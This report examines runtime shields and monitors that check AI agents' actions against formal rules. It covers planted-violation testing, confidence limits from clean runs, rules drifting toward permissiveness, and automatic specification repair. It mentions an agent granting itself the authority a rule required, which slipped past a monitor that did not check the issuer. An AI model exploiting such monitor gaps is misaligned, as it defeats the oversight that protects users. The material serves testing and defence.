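Planting violations, such as an unprotected deletion in a test folder, is quicker. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could put a casualty's record in a forbidden place without passing the relevant check. They had found each one by a different accident, so they wrote a test in which every tool that can place a record tries to put one somewhere forbidden, and each attempt must be refused. They also found that the agent could grant itself the authority that a rule required. This satisfied the formula because an authority existed, and the monitor did not check who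 had issued it.

Planted legitimate actions can also expose faults in a shield. In the same project, software generated random variations of the test runs, including harmless ones in which the agent had obtained permission before opening a channel to share data. The shield wrongly refused all 33 of these harmless runs because one part of the program looked up permissions by the destination's category and another by the partner's name. The hand-written attack had not exposed this mismatch because it involved no permission, so both lookups found nothing and the shield rightly refused it.

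The best evidence comes from a measure of harm that does not use the formula. Reddy and colleagues compared the airline's final database with the correct one and found that 78 per cent of the agent's failures had produced no error message from any tool. Palumbo and colleagues also report a measure of this kind, which is more informative than the zeros that their enforcement guarantees. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with its own test of whether an attack succeeded, their policy reduced the attack success rate from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent.

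For the coding agent, a script could check after each run whether the newest backup contains the last version of every deleted file. This check would reveal the lost budget whatever formula the shield used.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the team checks 300 independent runs with this script and finds no lost work. If the true share of harmful runs is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is just under 1 per cent, so the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one run in a hundred is harmful. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs.

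Even with this result, an agent that completes 1,000 runs a week could destroy work in nearly ten of them. A fault that harms one run in 200 has a 22 per cent chance of not appearing in 300 runs. To lower the limit to one in a thousand, the team would need about 3,000 clean runs.

The runs also have to test the rule. If the agent deleted something in only 30 of the 300 runs, the other 270 provide no information about deletions, and the limit for runs with a deletion is 9.5 per cent. If the script detects only half of all losses, every limit doubles.

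Kekatos and colleagues report such limits alongside their zero counts, using a slightly more cautious formula. None of nine hand-written attacks succeeded against their full set of monitors, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 29.9 per cent. In 12 attacked runs with a real language model, no shielded run reached the forbidden state, with an upper limit of 24.2 per cent. For 400 simulated missions, the limit was 1 per cent. They add that the generated tests vary only seven families of attack, so a low limit does not cover other kinds of attack.

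### Complaints find one kind of error

An employee whose legitimate deletion is blocked notices at once and has a reason to complain. When a shield wrongly allows a deletion, the employee notices nothing until somebody needs the file. A team that repairs its formulas mainly in response to complaints will therefore fix errors that make them too strict and leave errors that make them too permissive.

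Repairing a formula in response to complaints can make it too permissive. Suppose users complain about G(d → Y b), which blocks a second deletion after one backup. An engineer could replace Y b with ¬e S b, which is correct, or with O b, which is too permissive. Both changes end the complaints, because each complaint only identifies a run that the formula should allow, and even a formula that allowed every run would resolve them.

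System administrators face a similar problem when a user cannot open a file they are entitled to open. In *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?*, Xu, Naing and colleagues (2017) studied how administrators respond and found that the fix introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1 per cent of the cases. In *Multiview*, Shen, Shan and Zhou note that people may notice excessive permissions only after somebody exploits them.

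Suppose a rulebook contains ten formulas that are too strict and ten that are too permissive. Complaints lead to the repair of nine strict formulas, and an incident leads to the repair of one permissive formula. If 38.1 per cent of the nine repairs open a new gap, the rulebook is left with one strict error and about 12 permissive ones. The total has fallen from 20 to about 13 and complaints have nearly stopped, but the share of errors that let hazards through has risen from 50 to 93 per cent.

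Hospital software offers partial evidence. It raises an alert when a prescription meets a coded condition, and an error in that condition can cause needless alerts or missing ones. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases, which include both kinds of failure. A common cause was what this report calls a binding error, in which a list of ways to give a drug included some that do not deliver it to the whole body.

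In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, staff responsible for such software in an Australian health district said they depended on clinicians to report faults. One said, "you don't have anything that can alert you." Clinicians can see a needless alert, but they will notice a missing one only if they know it should have appeared.

None of these studies compares how often people report the two kinds of error, and none concerns shields, so the drift towards permissiveness is an inference. The drift may be weaker in hospitals. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how faulty alerts lead clinicians to override them. Someone who can dismiss an alert may never report it, so strict errors can persist too. Users usually can't dismiss a shield's block, which makes complaints more likely.

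Better messages seem to help. *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* reports a study in which 32 administrators worked on six real access problems. More informative log messages reduced the number of insecure fixes from 27 to 1 and cut diagnosis time by 64.2 per cent. A shield's message could also name the rule and the missing condition, for example "no backup since the edit at 14:05", so that the engineer repairs only that condition. After loosening the shield, the team should also rerun its forbidden test traces, such as bede.

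### Trial periods, versions and fallbacks

Reviewers can find many of the false blocks before they affect anyone if the new formula starts in a mode that only logs. The software records each action it would have blocked but lets the agent continue, and reviewers judge the recorded cases. If a shield is already running, it can stay in force while the new formula logs alongside it. The owner of the rule can then decide whether each action that only one of the formulas would block should be allowed.

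A logging monitor needs to keep checking after a violation. The verdict "violated" is normally final, so the monitor would otherwise miss any later violations. Alamdari and colleagues describe a version of their monitor that resets after each violation so it can count them.

A trial does not log hazards that the formula misses or prevent those that the formula catches, so it belongs where mistakes can be undone. Its counts also do not predict behaviour under enforcement, because an agent that is blocked tries something else. When Kekatos and colleagues ran a small language model behind their shield, the shield refused an average of 4.6 calls in each ordinary run, compared with 2.4 in runs with an attack.

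Each log entry should record which version of the rule, formula and bindings produced it. When the team corrects a formula, it can then run the new version over old logs. Alamdari and colleagues point out that any monitor can audit past runs by reading them one step at a time. Running a corrected backup rule over last month's log would reveal the lost budget. This works only if the log holds the original events. If it holds only the values of d, b and e, and the binding for d missed deletions by shell command, those deletions won't be in the log.

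The system also needs a fallback for cases it cannot decide. Reddy and colleagues let a call proceed if the check crashes, to avoid additional false blocks. Palumbo and colleagues let the user set the default for when no rule allows or denies an action. In Kekatos and colleagues' design, the shield can either refuse the action or refer it to a human operator when a verdict rests on a keyword match.

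Blocking can stop a mission from succeeding even when the rules are right. In 400 simulated missions, Kekatos and colleagues tested a planner that had no information about the rules. Without a shield, it delivered the casualty's record every time but broke the rules in 77 per cent of missions. With the shield, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85 per cent of missions. The other 60 missions were abandoned because no permitted destination was reachable.

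A reversible fallback also gives some protection against mistranslation, even when no one knows which formula is right. If the system moves "deleted" files to a holding area for 30 days, a wrongly allowed deletion does little harm, and a wrong block matters less because users can wait for a reviewer.

### What automatic repair can correct

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield that rewrites its own specification during operation. A specification in their system has two parts: assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the shield must enforce. One of their examples is a pump in a mine, with these guarantees:

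G(highwater → X pump)

G(methane → X ¬pump)

The pump must run after high water to prevent flooding and must be off after methane to prevent an explosion. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two guarantees contradict each other.

A checking program watches for events that break an assumption. When it finds one, a learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what happened. A synthesis program then tests whether a shield can still enforce the guarantees. If not, it returns a strategy by which the environment could force a violation, and the learning program uses this to weaken the guarantees too. In the mine, the repaired specification requires the pump to run after high water only if there is no methane.

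The ordinary shield met the guarantees in every training run but in no run after deployment, when high water and methane could occur together. The self-repairing shield met them in every run in both settings. Georgescu and colleagues define success as meeting the repaired guarantees, which are weaker than the originals, so the self-repairing shield's perfect score partly reflects the choice of standard. The comparison is still informative because the ordinary shield failed to meet even the weaker guarantees after deployment.

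Their soundness theorem proves that the new guarantees allow every trace the old ones allowed. So if the original formula allowed a harmful trace, the repaired formula does too, and this kind of automatic repair cannot correct a translation that was too permissive.

The method starts a repair only when an event occurs that the assumptions rule out. A mistranslation does not trigger one, because the coding agent can lose a budget file without any such event. The method corrects an environment model that is too narrow, along with guarantees that turn out to be too strict in the wider environment. A faulty sensor could trigger a wrong repair. If the methane detector stuck at "on", the next high water would look like a broken assumption, and the shield would stop requiring the pump to run.

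The theorem also does not determine which guarantee to weaken. Letting the pump run in methane whenever the water is high would equally remove the contradiction and satisfy every condition of the theorem. Choosing between a flood and an explosion requires knowing what the mine's owners want.

To close a gap, somebody has to supply a harmful run that the formula allowed. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) gives an example from simulated driving. A monitor missed two failures of a vision system, and the paper attributes them to a gap in the specification. It proposes a new formula, which with shorter names reads

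G(pedestrian) → ¬statue

The formula is evidently meant to say that the vision system should never label a real pedestrian as a statue. As printed, though, the "always" covers only the left side of the implication. The formula therefore applies only if a pedestrian is present at every step of the run, and even then it checks only the label at the first step. The intended formula is G(pedestrian → ¬statue). Checking it also requires knowing whether the object really is a pedestrian, and that information is available in a simulator but not in a car on the road. A repaired formula is a new translation, so it needs the same checks as the original.

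### How far the guarantee reaches

Researchers who build and survey these systems know about the problem but differ on where it lies. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) wants language models to help engineers write specifications and to predict what a system will do next, but insists that "monitor synthesis and enforcement must remain formal". If a prediction looks unreliable, the monitor discards it and returns to checking only what it has observed. Ferrando concludes that correctness is never compromised, even when the model's help fails.

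That is true of predictions, because the monitor can run without them. But it needs a formula, so there is no safe mode to return to when the translation is wrong. Ferrando accepts that subtle flaws in generated specifications could undermine the guarantees and lists this as an open problem. Formal synthesis is still valuable because it confines the doubt to the translation, the bindings and the model.

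The guarantee that Palumbo and colleagues give holds if the system intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. They assume that the policy expresses what the user wants, and write that if it omits a condition, "runtime enforcement cannot recover the missing intent". When a language model translates the policy, they recommend checking that each English requirement has at least one formal rule and that each formal rule has a basis in the English.

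Both checks could pass G(d → O b). The backup requirement has a formal rule, and that rule follows from the English, since a backup made after the last edit is also a backup made earlier. A reviewer would also have to ask whether the rule captures the whole requirement. Treating the accuracy of the policy as a separate duty avoids overstating what the theorem proves, but it leaves the user with a guarantee about one part of the system and a judgement about the other.

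Dantas and colleagues, whose main concern is the translation, warn that a checker with a wrong formula can report "no violation found" for an unsafe plan and so give false assurance. They cite a benchmark of models translating planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's output was well formed in 96.1 per cent of cases but correct in only 24.8 per cent, and the best specially trained model was correct in 34.2 per cent. Those models are old and planning problems are not safety rules, so the figures don't apply to current translators. The warning does not depend on the figures, because one wrong formula is enough to make a checker pass an unsafe plan.

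The survey's preferred measure has the same weakness. It is the share of tasks that an agent completes both correctly and safely, which exposes shields that achieve safety by preventing all useful work. But a plan counts as safe if it satisfies the formula, so the measure is wrong whenever the formula is.

### A model compliance statement

A report of "300 runs, 0 violations of the deletion policy" does not give readers enough information to judge it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a monitor can stay traceable to the specification from which engineers derived it, but that building the monitor does not by itself assure safety during operation. A useful report also traces the specification to the original English sentence and describes what happened in operation.

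The following example uses invented figures for the coding agent. The upper limit in the last row comes from applying the calculation above to the 120 runs that contained a deletion.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | In 300 runs, the shield allowed no recorded action that violated the formula below. |
| Rule, version 3 | "Delete only if a backup was made since the last edit." The folder's owner confirms that the first deletion also needs a backup. |
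| Formula, version 5 | G(d → (¬e S b)) |
| Bindings, version 8 | d: the file system removes a file from the folder, whatever program asked for it. b: the backup program confirms a complete copy of the folder. e: any program changes or adds a file. |
| Environment model | The agent performs one action at a time, and nobody else changes the folder during a run. The shield does not check this. |
| Enforcement | The shield checks each action before it takes effect. If the check crashes, the shield blocks the action and asks the owner. |
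| Evidence for the translation | Before seeing the formula, the owner accepted the traces eeee and bdde and rejected deee and bede. The formula agrees on all four. No one has checked the other 77 four-step traces by hand. |
| Evidence for the bindings | Testers planted 12 forbidden deletions, using different tools, and the shield blocked 11. It missed a command that empties a file without removing it. The owner has yet to decide whether the rule covers this. |
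| Activity | The monitor and the file system both counted 412 completed deletions, in 120 of the runs. The shield blocked 14 more. Reviewers found that the rule forbade 13 of these and allowed one. |
| Harm, measured without the formula | After each run, a script looked for the last version of every deleted file in the newest backup. It found them all. With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 2.5 per cent of runs with deletions lose work, if such runs are independent and future ones resemble these. |
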